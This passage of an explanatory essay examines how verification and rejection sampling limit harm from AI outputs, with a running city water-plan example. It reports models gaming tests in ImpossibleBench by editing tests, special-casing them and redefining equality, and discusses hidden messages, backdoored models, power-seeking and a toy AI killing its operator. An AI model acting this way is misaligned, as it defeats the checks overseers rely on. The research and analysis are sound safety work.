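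A second experiment used random 64-bit strings, with a hostile source that fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to a secret message. Consensus sampling suppressed long messages much more than short ones. A safe source produces a one-bit message by accident about half the time, so its output differs too little from the hostile source's for the algorithm to make much use of the difference. A safe source produces a 16-bit message by accident only about once in 65,000 strings.

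Real models may agree far less than these sources did. Kalai and colleagues measure the *overlap* of the safe models by adding up, over all outputs, the lowest probability that any safe model gives each one. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, and the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time after ten rounds. The overlap can shrink exponentially as texts get longer, and Vyas and colleagues found very little of it in their experiments, even between models that shared a training method. The algorithm is much better suited to short answers, such as yes or no.

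To increase the overlap, Kalai and colleagues propose steering several large models towards a common target. The target could be a small, weak model restricted to a verified set of outputs, such as valid proofs of a theorem. The small model's outputs are unlikely to contain anything hidden, and the restriction makes up for its lack of ability. For the city, several independently built planners could each be steered towards the same restricted distribution, and consensus sampling would guard against one of them cheating.

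Agreement among the planners wouldn't guard against a mistake they all share. If every planner learned from engineers who had forgotten about the neighbours' wells, the planners would agree on plans that drain those wells as readily as on good ones. Similarly, a malicious prompt that works on most language models can get through, although a hidden trigger planted in only one model achieves little because the others don't respond to it.

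### A variant that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a version of consensus sampling that never abstains. After R rejections, it keeps the few rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. It then returns the one with the largest total probability under the models most likely to produce it.

This adds a term to the risk bound, equal to the chance of reaching the final step, (1 − Z)ᴿ, times the chance that the final step returns something harmful. The paper argues that this term becomes negligible as R grows. But if Z is 0.1 and R is 10, the first factor is still 35%, and the proof sets no useful limit on the second. A larger R shrinks this term but raises the rest of the bound, which is R times the risk of the safe models.

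The reported results favour the variant strongly, with an average "safe rate" of 77% against 13% for the original. The safe rate counts responses that came from a safe model as a share of all requests, so each abstention lowers it just as an unsafe response does. Separating the outcomes gives a different picture:

| Setting and method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
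| Unsafe minority, original | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Unsafe minority, variant | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Colluding models, original | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| Colluding models, variant | 68% | 32% | 0% |

The variant returned about twice as many answers from unsafe models per request as the original. But when the unsafe models were a minority and didn't collude, 17% of the variant's answers came from unsafe models, compared with 28% of the original's. On these figures, the variant is better for users who keep asking until they get an answer, and the original is better for users who accept a refusal.

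Even that comparison is weak, because the unsafe models were simulated and the metric tracks which model produced a response, not whether the response did harm. The two can differ because consensus sampling is designed to accept an unsafe model's output when the safe models would have produced it about as often.

### Keeping a chatbot on its subject

Emde, Paren and colleagues use repeated rejection to stop a specialized chatbot from answering questions outside its subject. In *Shh, Don’t Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (2025), they pair a capable general model with a small *guide model* trained only on text about the permitted subject. Their algorithm, VALID, adapts the rejection rule of Vyas and colleagues by using the guide in place of the safe model. It rejects any response to which the general model assigns a much higher probability than the guide does, and it abstains after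 T rejections.

Let b be the permitted gap in bits per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Any response of n tokens that VALID accepts is at most 2ᵇⁿ times as likely under the general model as under the guide. With up to T draws, the probability of returning that response is therefore at most T × 2ᵇⁿ times its probability under the guide. The guide doesn't take the user's prompt as input, so this bound holds for every prompt, including one an attacker designed to get around the chatbot's restrictions.

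For medical questions, Emde and colleagues used a general model with 8 billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. They chose settings that kept the bound at or below one in 100,000 for each off-topic response in their test set. With a single draw allowed, VALID then wrongly rejected about 15% of the on-topic test responses. The general model's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4% to 66.7% when correct answers also had to pass the check. With a bound of one in 10 billion, it fell to 47.7%. Allowing more draws recovers some of the lost answers, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of draws allowed.

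These bounds apply to one response at a time. There are far more than 100,000 possible off-topic responses, so limiting the probability of each to one in 100,000 doesn't by itself make an off-topic response unlikely. Adding up the bounds would limit the total probability, but Emde and colleagues consider that intractable because there are too many possible responses.

The same check could help if the city distrusts the AI that proposes the plans. The city could use a model of careful engineers as the guide and reject any verified plan that the AI is much more likely to propose than the engineers would be. This would limit the risk relative to the engineers, but the city would need to compute both probabilities for every plan, which a proof-based verifier doesn't require.

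A guide can also miss a problem that depends on the question, because it isn't given the question. Emde and colleagues use the example of a tax-advice chatbot. "Once a year" is a proper answer when a user asks how often a tax report is due, but VALID might also accept it when a user asks how often to shower.

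## When do loopholes have little probability under the base distribution?

A random draw from a verified set rarely picks a loophole if the loopholes hold only a small share of the set's probability, however many of them there are. When the base distribution imitates people, harms that need an unusual, precisely arranged plan usually have very little probability. Random choice gives no protection against harms that ordinary plans routinely cause, because those have a lot of probability. It also gives no protection when a specification is so demanding that hardly any harmless option can meet it.

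### Why the number of loopholes doesn't matter

The risk after verification is P(L)/P(S), a ratio of probabilities, not counts. Counting plans gives the same answer when every plan is equally likely, but real proposals are far from equally likely.

Suppose the city's verified set contains 20,000 ordinary pumping schedules, all harmless, and a trillion odd ones, all of which damage the neighbours' wells by switching pumps on and off in patterns engineers would almost never propose. These loopholes outnumber the good plans by 50 million to one, so a system that gave every verified plan the same chance would almost certainly choose a loophole. But if engineers propose an ordinary schedule 2% of the time and any of the odd ones one time in a billion, then a verified plan sampled from their proposals has only a one in 20 million chance of being a loophole.

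A single loophole can also make the risk high. If the engineers' standard summer schedule drains the wells, and they propose it 1% of the time, it makes up half of a verified set whose total probability is 2%.

### Rare arrangements and routine side effects

Suppose a plan could crack the neighbouring district's old water main by sending pressure pulses through a shared pipe, but only if 40 pump settings each take one particular value out of ten. If the engineers choose those settings independently and without regard to the old main, the plan's base probability is about one in 10⁴⁰, or 133 bits. The city's looser verifier applies 5.6 bits of selection, and even a verifier that passed one plan in a trillion would apply only 40 bits.

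Draining the wells is different because it takes no precision. If 30% of ordinary plans overdraw the aquifer, and those plans pass the verifier at the average rate, then 30% of verified plans overdraw it too.

Specification writers omit requirements for at least two reasons. They omit some, such as "don't flood the high street", because no engineer would propose a plan that violates them. These omissions are nearly harmless as long as P imitates engineers. They omit others because engineers routinely cause an effect without noticing it, such as a slow fall in a water table that nobody measures. These omissions are dangerous, and the specification's writers are badly placed to tell which kind they have made.

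Rare harms can also add up, because P(L) covers every unmodeled harm. A thousand unrelated harms, each with a base probability of one in a million, total 0.1%. If every plan that causes one of these harms passes verification, and P(S) is 2%, the combined risk is 0.1% / 2% = 5%.

### What the demonstrations have to show

Imitation helps only if the people imitated avoid the harms that the specification leaves out. Carey makes this an explicit condition for quantilizers. If a designer forgets to penalize some failure, the demonstrations must show people mostly avoiding it.

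The condition amounts to a limit on k, the average unstated loss in the demonstrations. The bounds on expected harm are multiples of k. Without such a limit, no selection rule can guarantee low expected harm, because the unstated loss could fall on exactly the options the rule prefers.

The condition is hard to satisfy because it depends on which schedules P is trained on. Suppose a hydrologist at the waterworks vetoes any schedule that would endanger the wells. If P is trained on the schedules that the city ran, it will reflect those vetoes, but if it is trained on the engineers' drafts, it will also give probability to schedules that the hydrologist would have vetoed.

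The data can also omit information the engineers used. Suppose they pump heavily on 30% of days, and only when a gauge shows that the water table is high. The archive records the pump settings but not the gauge readings. A model trained on the archive will match that overall frequency, but it will sometimes pump heavily when the water table is low and drain the wells, which the engineers never did.

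Conditions can also change. Schedules from ten wet years did no damage to the wells because rain refilled the aquifer each winter, but the same schedules might empty it in a drought. The relevant k is the one for the system's current situation, and old demonstrations can't supply it.

### Random plans weighted by length

A much less human base distribution covers all writable plans and gives shorter ones more weight. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan from this distribution, knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing fast whole-brain emulation (a computer simulation of a human brain). He claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. His plan is in effect drawn from a verified set whose only requirement is that the plan succeeds.

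Bensinger gives three reasons:

1. The task is so hard that succeeding usually requires gaining enough knowledge and capability to do many other dangerous things.
2. A plan is likelier to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. These are *convergent instrumental strategies*, steps that help with almost any goal.
3. People are made of usable matter and depend on food, water and air that a plan could put to other uses. They are also potential threats, because they could build a rival AI.

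He allows that some successful plans are safe, but thinks the vast majority are not.

The first premise shows only that a successful plan would have the means to do harm. The argument depends mostly on the second, which doesn't follow from weighting plans by length. Suppose each extra bit in a plan's description halves its base probability. If a modest plan succeeds half the time, and 100 extra bits of instructions for seizing resources would make success certain, those instructions double the chance of passing but divide the base probability by 2¹⁰⁰. A random draw would nearly always return the modest plan.

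A better version of the argument compares how many bits must be right in each kind of plan. A dangerous plan that first secures overwhelming resources may be able to leave the rest almost unspecified, since nearly any continuation then works, and all the continuations together are about as probable as the opening itself. In a modest plan, every step has to be right. If the dangerous plan needs 100 fewer correct bits than any harmless one, it is 2¹⁰⁰ times as probable. If it needs 100 more, we can ignore it.

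So Bensinger's near-certainty isn't strange in itself, because this base distribution tends to produce near-certainty in one direction or the other. A plan that transforms the world may need many extra instructions to keep people alive, which supports his conclusion. But a plan can be short if it leaves the work to existing laboratories and companies, which already keep people alive without instructions. Nobody has worked out which kind of plan is shorter for a task like brain emulation.

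### Is the danger in the plans or in how the AI chooses?

Bensinger argues that the danger comes from the task itself, not from anything special about the AI that carries it out. Alex Turner, whose doctoral research was on this question, disagrees in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Turner uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. The claim that most successful plans are dangerous depends on a choice of distribution over those plans, and weighting them by length is already an assumption about how AIs choose. An AI that is averse to lying would choose different plans from one that hates people.

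A correct safety constraint lowers the chance of success by some amount, which Turner calls the *alignment tax*. The size of the tax depends on the facts about the task. For a task like torturing everyone forever, no safe plan exists, so the danger comes from the task itself. If safe plans are easy to find, any danger comes from how the AI chooses. Most tasks fall in between, where the facts determine how large the tax is and the AI's way of choosing determines whether it accepts that lower chance of success.

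A commenter on the essay objects that Turner's "psychology" amounts to a prior over policies, which is the base distribution P. Turner's point is then that P(L)/P(S) depends on P. This is plainly true, but in a separate comment a reader doubts that it answers Bensinger. Suppose you slide a door shut between two containers of gas. You will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangements of the particles are that lopsided. This explanation holds even though you could, in principle, track every particle and work the door to let them through in one direction only. Similarly, "most programs that achieve this also kill everyone" might be a good first explanation of why a particular AI killed everyone, even though another AI could have behaved differently.

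The gas explanation works because how people close doors has nothing to do with where the particles are. Nobody can assume that AI systems' plans are similarly unrelated to human survival. Developers train these systems on text by people who want to live, then train them further to behave acceptably, so their plans depend at least somewhat on what people care about. The reader who drew the comparison takes no firm position on whether it holds, and says only that Turner's argument doesn't settle it.

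Bensinger argues more directly that current machine learning will produce systems whose plans resemble random ones more than human ones. He applies this even to systems that imitate people, since a system doesn't need to be human to model humans, "any more than you need to be a cloud" to model clouds. For a single draw, though, a system's internal workings affect safety only through the probabilities of its outputs. An alien process that proposed each plan exactly as often as careful engineers do would be just as safe.

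### The murderous shortcut

Some actions make success easier at every later step, and these can dominate the verified set even if the base distribution makes them extraordinarily rare. A toy model called the murderous shortcut shows how. An AI builds a tower of N toy bricks with a human operator nearby. At each step it draws one of four actions, independently of the earlier ones:

- place a normal brick, with probability 1/4;
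- place a wobbly brick, with probability 1/4;
- kill the operator and place a normal brick, with probability p = 10⁻²⁰;
- do nothing, with the remaining probability of just under 1/2.

A run passes if each of the N steps adds a brick and the tower stands. The specification doesn't mention the operator. We discard the runs that fail and examine the rest.

First suppose that wobbly bricks cause no trouble. Each step then adds a brick with probability 1/2 + p, where 1/2 is the probability of adding it without killing the operator. The probability that the operator survives a passing run is 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ. This stays above one half until the tower has about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ bricks, so the operator is safe for any tower anyone could build.

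Now suppose the operator is clumsy and knocks the tower over if it contains a wobbly brick. If the AI kills the operator, it can place wobbly bricks freely from then on.

1. A passing run with no killing needs a normal brick at every step, which has probability (1/4)ᴺ.
2. A passing run with a killing at step k needs k − 1 normal bricks, then the killing, then N − k bricks of either kind. Its probability is about (1/4)ᵏ⁻¹ × p × (1/2)ᴺ⁻ᵏ.
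3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 4p × 2ᴺ⁻ᵏ.
4. Adding this up over every possible k gives odds of about 4p × (2ᴺ − 1) that a passing run includes a killing.

| Bricks in the tower | Chance that a passing run kills the operator |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0045% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

Killing the operator has a probability of about 2⁻⁶⁶, but it saves one bit of selection on every later brick, so after about 65 bricks the savings offset its rarity. To keep the operator probably safe through a 1,000-brick tower, p would have to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which no realistic safety training could achieve or confirm.

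The same thing could happen with a year-long water plan. Suppose the city can meet demand from its existing sources only by balancing them carefully every week, and half of the weekly schedules engineers might draw up fail. An enormous borehole into the shared aquifer would make every schedule work. The borehole saves one bit per week, or 52 bits over the year, so plans that begin with it would dominate the verified set even if engineers proposed one only once in a trillion plans.

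Both examples depend heavily on how competent the base distribution is. If the AI places a normal brick 99% of the time and a wobbly one 1%, killing the operator saves only about 0.015 bits per brick, so the danger point moves from 65 bricks to about 4,100.

Drawing each step independently is also unrealistic for a distribution that imitates people. Someone who has placed 60 bricks carefully will probably place the next one carefully too. Suppose that in 1% of runs the AI imitates a careful builder who never places a wobbly brick. Then at least 1% of all runs pass without a killing, however tall the tower. Killings occur in at most N × p of runs, so the risk after selection is at most 100 × N × p, or 10⁻¹⁵ for 1,000 bricks. The shortcut dominates the passing runs in the original model because nobody in it can reliably build a tower. If the base distribution includes even a small minority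 of people who can do the whole task properly, the share of runs that pass harmlessly doesn't fall toward zero as the task gets longer.

### Trained models as base distributions

In practice P will probably be a trained model, which only approximates the people it learned from. It can be very accurate on average and still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose engineers propose a certain kind of draining plan once in a million plans, and the model proposes it once in a thousand. This mistake adds only about 0.0014 bits per plan to the model's prediction error, which nobody would notice. But if all plans of this kind pass, and P(S) is 2%, the risk to the wells is 5% instead of 0.005%.

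A model also learns from sources other than careful people. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) examine language models as predictors of what text is likely to appear in the world. They think it is fairly safe to predict text written only by people, even unusual people, but not text written by AI systems. They show GPT-3.5 finishing an article on the future of AI with a line crediting it to "an AI writer". This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had fine-tuned that version and may have biased it towards calling itself an AI. But their general point holds without the example, because the share of AI-written text in training data grows as AI systems write more of what is online.

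Further training changes P again. If developers have trained the model against the same verifier, for instance, it may have learned to produce loopholes.

### When almost nothing harmless can pass

The verified set contains both loopholes and harmless options, so the risk of sampling a loophole is P(L), the probability of loopholes under the base distribution P, divided by the total probability of the set. This risk approaches one as the probability of the harmless options in the set approaches zero, even if loopholes are very rare under P.

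In the earlier case, the city's loopholes have a base probability of 0.001%, and nearly 2% of plans pass and are harmless, so the risk is 0.05%. In a drought, the river runs low and most of the harmless plans no longer deliver enough water. If only 0.001% of plans now pass and are harmless, the risk rises to 50% because there are fewer harmless alternatives, even though the engineers are no more inclined to drain the wells than before.

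In the extreme case, the base distribution has no influence. Suppose one action leads to a single outcome and another keeps three outcomes open, and the specification accepts exactly one of the four. For three of the four possible specifications, every passing plan begins with the second action. The system keeps drawing until it finds such a plan, however rarely P produces one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a much more general result. Many decision rules, including some random ones, are *retargetable*, which roughly means that changing the goal redirects the choice. This is enough to produce a tendency to seek power, so replacing maximization with random choice doesn't by itself remove that tendency.

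Hubinger and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the source of an output. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong chess game was two exceptional human players. By 2022, it was almost certainly an AI, because people hardly ever play that well. Likewise, if we ask a predictive model for a complete solution to the problem of making AI safe, dated a year from now, the model may assign a higher probability to a malign superhuman AI having written a fake one to manipulate the reader than to people having solved the problem so quickly. It would then predict what such an AI would write.

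For a rough calculation, suppose that the model gives one in a million odds that a malign AI is the source, and that such a source would always pass the check:

| Share of human-written outputs that pass | Share of passing outputs with a malign source |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | 99% |

Once the request is less probable than a malign AI source, that AI becomes the more likely explanation. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a floor, set by the probability the model assigns to such an AI already existing. Adding reassuring details to the request doesn't avoid this floor, because a sufficiently capable AI could fake those too. The floor depends on the model's own estimate, which may differ from ours.

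The assumption that a malign source always passes is reasonable when the check is for something that can be faked, such as an announcement or a favourable review. It's less reasonable when the check requires a proof about pipe pressure. A plan passes the city's verifier only if it meets the specification, and the model's ability limits whether it can write such a plan, whichever author it is imitating. Still, a model that imitates ordinary engineers may write ordinary plans even when it could do better, so a demanding specification could favour outputs in which it imitates something more capable.

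Hubinger and colleagues doubt that requiring machine-checkable proofs would help. They argue that we can't formally verify most of what we would want from a powerful AI, and that the verification would probably have weaknesses of its own, especially if people read the output. They also assume that reading output from a predicted malign superintelligence is always fatal. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic and seems too strong for a list of pump settings.

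Their most practical suggestion is to ask for less. They propose writing a series of requests, each less likely than the one before, and stopping when the outputs no longer improve, because a more demanding request would then add risk without benefit. They also suggest splitting a large job into separate requests that are each fairly likely, without feeding the results of one into the next, since conditioning on a year of research that appears overnight means conditioning on something improbable. In a drought, the city could let the pipe pressure fall a little below its usual range, or ration demand, until ordinary plans pass again.

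## How often are options that pass a check flawed in practice?

In experiments with AI-written code, roughly one in ten to one in three programs that pass a check are still wrong. On hard tasks, most of a weak model's passing programs can be wrong. The share of wrong programs depends on the model, the difficulty of the task and how thorough the check is.

### Why look at code?

People who program with language models often have the model write a program, run the program against some tests, and have the model try again if a test fails. This is rejection sampling. The base distribution P is whatever the model tends to write for that task, S is the set of programs that pass, and L is the set of loopholes, programs that pass but don't do what the task asked. Researchers can estimate P(L)/P(S) by running the passing programs against a fuller set of tests that played no part in the selection and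 measuring the share that fail.

The comparison has limits. Tests let through some mistakes that a proof would catch, which makes code look worse than a verified system.

Code also looks better because the ordinary tests and the fuller tests both check whether the program does its job, so a wrong program is more likely than a right one to fail the ordinary tests. But there is no particular reason to expect a plan that drains the neighbours' wells to fail a check on pipe pressure.

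A wrong answer to a programming exercise also harms nobody. These experiments measure how many flaws get through a check, not the chance of a catastrophe.

### Programs that pass the tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested models on two collections of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP. Each collection comes with a few tests per exercise, and other researchers had written extended versions with many more. The models ranged from small open ones, such as Vicuna 7B and CodeGen, to GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise and 50 per MBPP exercise. For each model, the paper compared the share of correct programs among all those it wrote with the share among those that passed the original tests.

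The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some weaker models' passing programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so generating more attempts could not bring those models up to GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

Stroebl and colleagues give figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from which we can work out how often programs that pass the HumanEval tests are wrong. They class 58% of the exercises as easy for this model and 42% as hard. The tests accept every correct program and reject 75% of the incorrect ones.

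| | Easy exercises | Hard exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before any check | 13% | 87% |
| Pass the tests | 90% | 35% |
| Wrong among those that pass | 4% | 63% |

The tests lower the share of wrong programs in both columns. On hard exercises they reject three in four wrong programs, but most programs that pass are still wrong because the model writes so few correct ones. If the model generates programs for every exercise until one passes, about 28% of the final programs are wrong.

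These figures are approximate because they assume only two levels of difficulty and a single catch rate. In the real data, most of the wrong programs that passed came from exercises with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

One exercise asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A program by CodeGen did this but also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

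Other failures are more debatable. Some programs failed an extended test because they raised an error on an empty list instead of returning an empty list, and the exercises are often vague about such cases. This may inflate the count of wrong programs a little, though the extended tests must also miss some bugs, which may lower it a little.

The wrong programs that passed also ignored instructions about naming, line length and comments more often than the correct ones did, which the tests didn't measure. A rule about names might therefore remove a larger share of the wrong programs than of the correct ones, even though names don't affect what a program does.

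### Later passes are worse than early ones

Each draw is independent of the previous ones, but Stroebl and colleagues found that a program that passes after many failures is more likely to be wrong than one that passes at once, because a failure is evidence that the exercise is hard. Using the figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a single failure raises the chance that the exercise is hard from 42% to 83%. The chance that a passing program is wrong is 16% on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third.

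A cap on draws therefore lowers the risk per answer here, as it did for the city's mix of easy and hard requests. Stroebl and colleagues looked for the best cap by assigning a value of 1 to a right program and a penalty to a wrong one. When the penalty was four times the value of a right program, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they examined, even with free computing. When the penalty was ten times that value, the best cap for almost every model was zero attempts.

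The share of wrong programs grew much more slowly with the number of attempts for the Code Llama and Command models than for other models, and the researchers could find no intuitive reason for the difference.

### Do stronger models fool the tests more often?

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reanalysed the same programs and measured the share of each model's wrong programs that pass the original tests. On HumanEval, this share ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking 17 models by this share gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

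Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but it seems to show the opposite, since the earlier paper found that the problem is worse for weaker models. Both findings can be true because the 2024 paper measured the chance that a passing program is wrong, while the later one measured the chance that a wrong program passes.

Here is an example with 1,000 programs from each of two models. The pass rates for wrong programs are the two from HumanEval, and the numbers of right programs are invented:

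| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs, all of which pass | 100 | 850 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 150 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 14 | 47 |
| Wrong among those that pass | 12% | 5% |

A wrong program from the stronger model is about 20 times as likely to pass the check as one from the weaker model, but the stronger model writes so few wrong programs that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct. It is therefore the better choice for someone who keeps drawing until a program passes. But with only one draw per task, the stronger model more often produces a wrong program that passes, 47 times in 1,000 against 14, because the weaker model's programs usually fail the check.

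The stronger model's mistakes are probably harder to catch because its flawed programs almost work. They fail only on unusual inputs, and a short list of tests leaves out most of those.

The formula for residual risk depends on how often harmful options pass, and a rate measured with one generator may be far too low for a better one. Iyengar found that adjusting the passing score avoids this problem for reward models, which give each answer a score instead of a pass or fail. With a fixed passing score, the wrong answers of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed more often than those of an 8-billion-parameter one for 16 of 19 reward models. When the passing score was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, which is what chance would give. This adjustment isn't possible for a verifier that either finds a proof or doesn't,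 because it has no passing score.

Checking the same answer again doesn't always help either. Iyengar also tested eight language models as judges of answers to mathematics problems. A majority vote over nine judgements accepted slightly more wrong answers than a single judgement did, 53% against 51%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same kind of vote reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Voting helps when the judges make different mistakes, but a third of the wrong mathematics answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models.

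### When the check is a proof

Stroebl and colleagues treat proof checkers as verifiers that never accept a wrong answer. This is reasonable for a correctly stated mathematical theorem. But checking a program requires a specification, which researchers increasingly let a language model write.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested two systems that write programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and then translate them into an ordinary programming language. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.7.

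The verifier accepted 99.1% of the HumanEval programs from a reproduction of an earlier research system, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no *postcondition*, a statement of what the output must be. For these, the verifier had proved other properties, such as that the program eventually stops. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues don't blame the system, since the examples in its prompt had no postconditions. A program without a postcondition can still be correct, but with so many missing, the 99.1% verification rate is almost no evidence that the programs do their job.

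The other system was their own, and it required a proof that each program met a separate specification written by an AI agent. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. These are probably the closest existing measurements of P(L)/P(S) for a verifier that uses proofs. They aren't exact, because the system revises failed attempts instead of sampling new ones. Some failures could also come from the translation or the hidden tests, and a careful human might write better specifications than the agent did.

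A specification can be too weak in a way that is easy to see afterwards. In an example from Vempaty and colleagues, the task is to return the largest number in a list, but the specification accepts any output that isn't negative, so a program can pass even if it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7].

Other gaps are harder to spot. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) includes a task to sort a list and remove duplicates. Its specification requires the result to be in order, and requires that a number be in the result if and only if it is in the original list and appears once in the result. An empty result meets the second requirement because both sides of the condition are false for every number. A reader could easily miss this and think the result must contain every number from the list once. A language model submitted a program that always returns an empty list, with a valid proof.

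Trivial specifications seem to be less common than weak ones. *Re:Form* (2025), a study of models trained to write Dafny, sorted 115 failures by cause. The specification was too weak in 60, the verifier couldn't prove it in 51, and it was trivial in only 4. This matters because trivial specifications are easy to detect automatically, while weak ones can look sensible.

A specification can also copy the program's mistake. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models incorrect programs along with the requirements and asked for a formal specification. Sometimes the incorrect program met the resulting specification. In more than half of these cases (82% for GPT-5.5), the program had misled the model into describing what the program did instead of the required behavior. Similarly, if the city's engineers based their specification on last year's pumping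 schedules, and those schedules drained the wells, the specification would allow draining them again.

One way to catch weak specifications is to test them against examples of bad output. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 wrote specifications for 110 Dafny programs. The researchers added statements that should be impossible to prove, and if the verifier proved one, the model had to try again. This caught some weak specifications that the verifier had accepted, but the method only works if somebody thinks of the bad example.

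Fonseca and colleagues counted bugs in verified distributed systems rather than the share of verified programs that are flawed, so their study doesn't give a comparable rate.

### When every pass is a loophole

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions, so that no correct program could pass. For example, if a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to follow the description wherever it conflicted with the tests. Every program that passes is therefore a loophole, so P(L)/P(S) is exactly one, and the right response is to give up.

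Many models passed coding tasks whose tests had been altered. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered tasks in one set based on repairs to real software projects and 54% in another, but only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems with one altered test. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognized the test and returned the required value, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true.

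These percentages measure how often the models found a loophole when nothing else could pass, so they don't measure how often a passing program is flawed in ordinary work, where correct programs can pass too. The models could also read the tests and make up to ten submissions with feedback, so they weren't drawing blindly from a fixed distribution.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate on the impossible tasks fell to nearly zero. A model that can't see the tests will rarely produce the required wrong value by chance, so these loopholes were very unlikely to be exploited under blind sampling but likely to be exploited once the model could see the tests. Hiding the tests also made the models do worse on the original, possible tasks. Letting the models read but not edit the tests restored that performance and prevented tampering, but it didn't stop the other tricks.

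Stricter instructions and the option to stop and ask for human help also lowered the rates, often by a lot. On one set of short problems, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the software repairs, the option to ask for help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, another OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude Opus 4.1. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates for current ones may be quite different.

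### How often do checks reject good work?

False rejections, which lower P(S), seem to be very common when AI systems write the checks.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, asked 19 models to write verifiers for 222 tasks, such as using software tools correctly or repairing code. They then ran each verifier on solutions the model hadn't seen. Depending on the model, the verifiers accepted 21% to 70% of the valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of the invalid ones.

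In one task, an assistant had to handle a bank customer's card request. The model wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools but left out a harmless query that the task allowed. The verifier rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that query. The model's own trial solution didn't use it, but the model submitted the verifier without getting even that solution to pass.

GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score. Its verifiers accepted 67% of valid solutions and at most 5.4% of invalid ones. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong also depends on how many solutions were valid before the check. Suppose one solution is sampled per task and the wrong ones resemble those in the benchmark. About 7% of accepted solutions would be wrong if half of all solutions were valid, and about 42% if only a tenth were. A verifier that accepted every valid solution and the same share of invalid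 ones would lower the 42% to 33%, so false rejections account for a modest part of the risk in this example.

Most of the false rejections don't amplify loopholes. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of false rejections came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. A system with such a verifier never acts, so it is useless for the task but can't select a loophole. Only the remaining false rejections shift probability towards whatever still passes.

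Checks written for established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and dropped 45 because of defects in the original material. In 35 of those, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents repair old software and build engineering programs from written descriptions, then graded the results with hidden verifiers. They recorded 28 defects in these verifiers, of which 24 made them reject correct work and 2 made them accept incorrect work. The researchers had first blamed the AI model in all but one case.

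Some of the false rejections came from standards that nobody could meet by following the instructions. Liu and colleagues solved each case using the method the description prescribed, and found four error limits that this method didn't meet. Another defect was found when three models produced identical currency figures that disagreed with the official answer, which used a scale factor the description never defined.

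The most serious false acceptance involved a program for simulating the flow of fluids. A real simulation divides space into a grid and calculates the flow step by step. One 134-line submission had no grid and instead used exact formulas printed in the task description. It reported an error measure of zero, which the verifier accepted without calculating it. The program got full marks after the researchers renamed one output. They withdrew an earlier claim that passing this task showed an ability to write real simulations.

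The ratio of 24 to 2 probably understates how often bad work gets through. Somebody is likely to investigate when a verifier rejects work that looks right, but nobody has an obvious reason to look when it accepts work that is wrong. At the city's waterworks, for example, nobody would question a verified plan until the neighbours' wells ran dry.

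## When does choosing the best verified option favour loopholes?

Choosing the best verified option favours loopholes when they tend to get higher proxy scores than the harmless options. If every loophole outranks every harmless option, the system always picks a loophole, however rare loopholes are. If score and harm are unrelated, ranking doesn't change the expected risk, and if loopholes score badly, ranking removes them. Loopholes often score well because a plan that does nothing to avoid a harm can do better on everything else.

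### Ten loopholes under three rankings

Suppose the city ranks its 20,000 equally likely verified plans by cost, and 10 of them drain the neighbours' wells. It then draws at random from the cheapest ones. The risk to the wells depends on where the 10 loopholes fall in the ranking:

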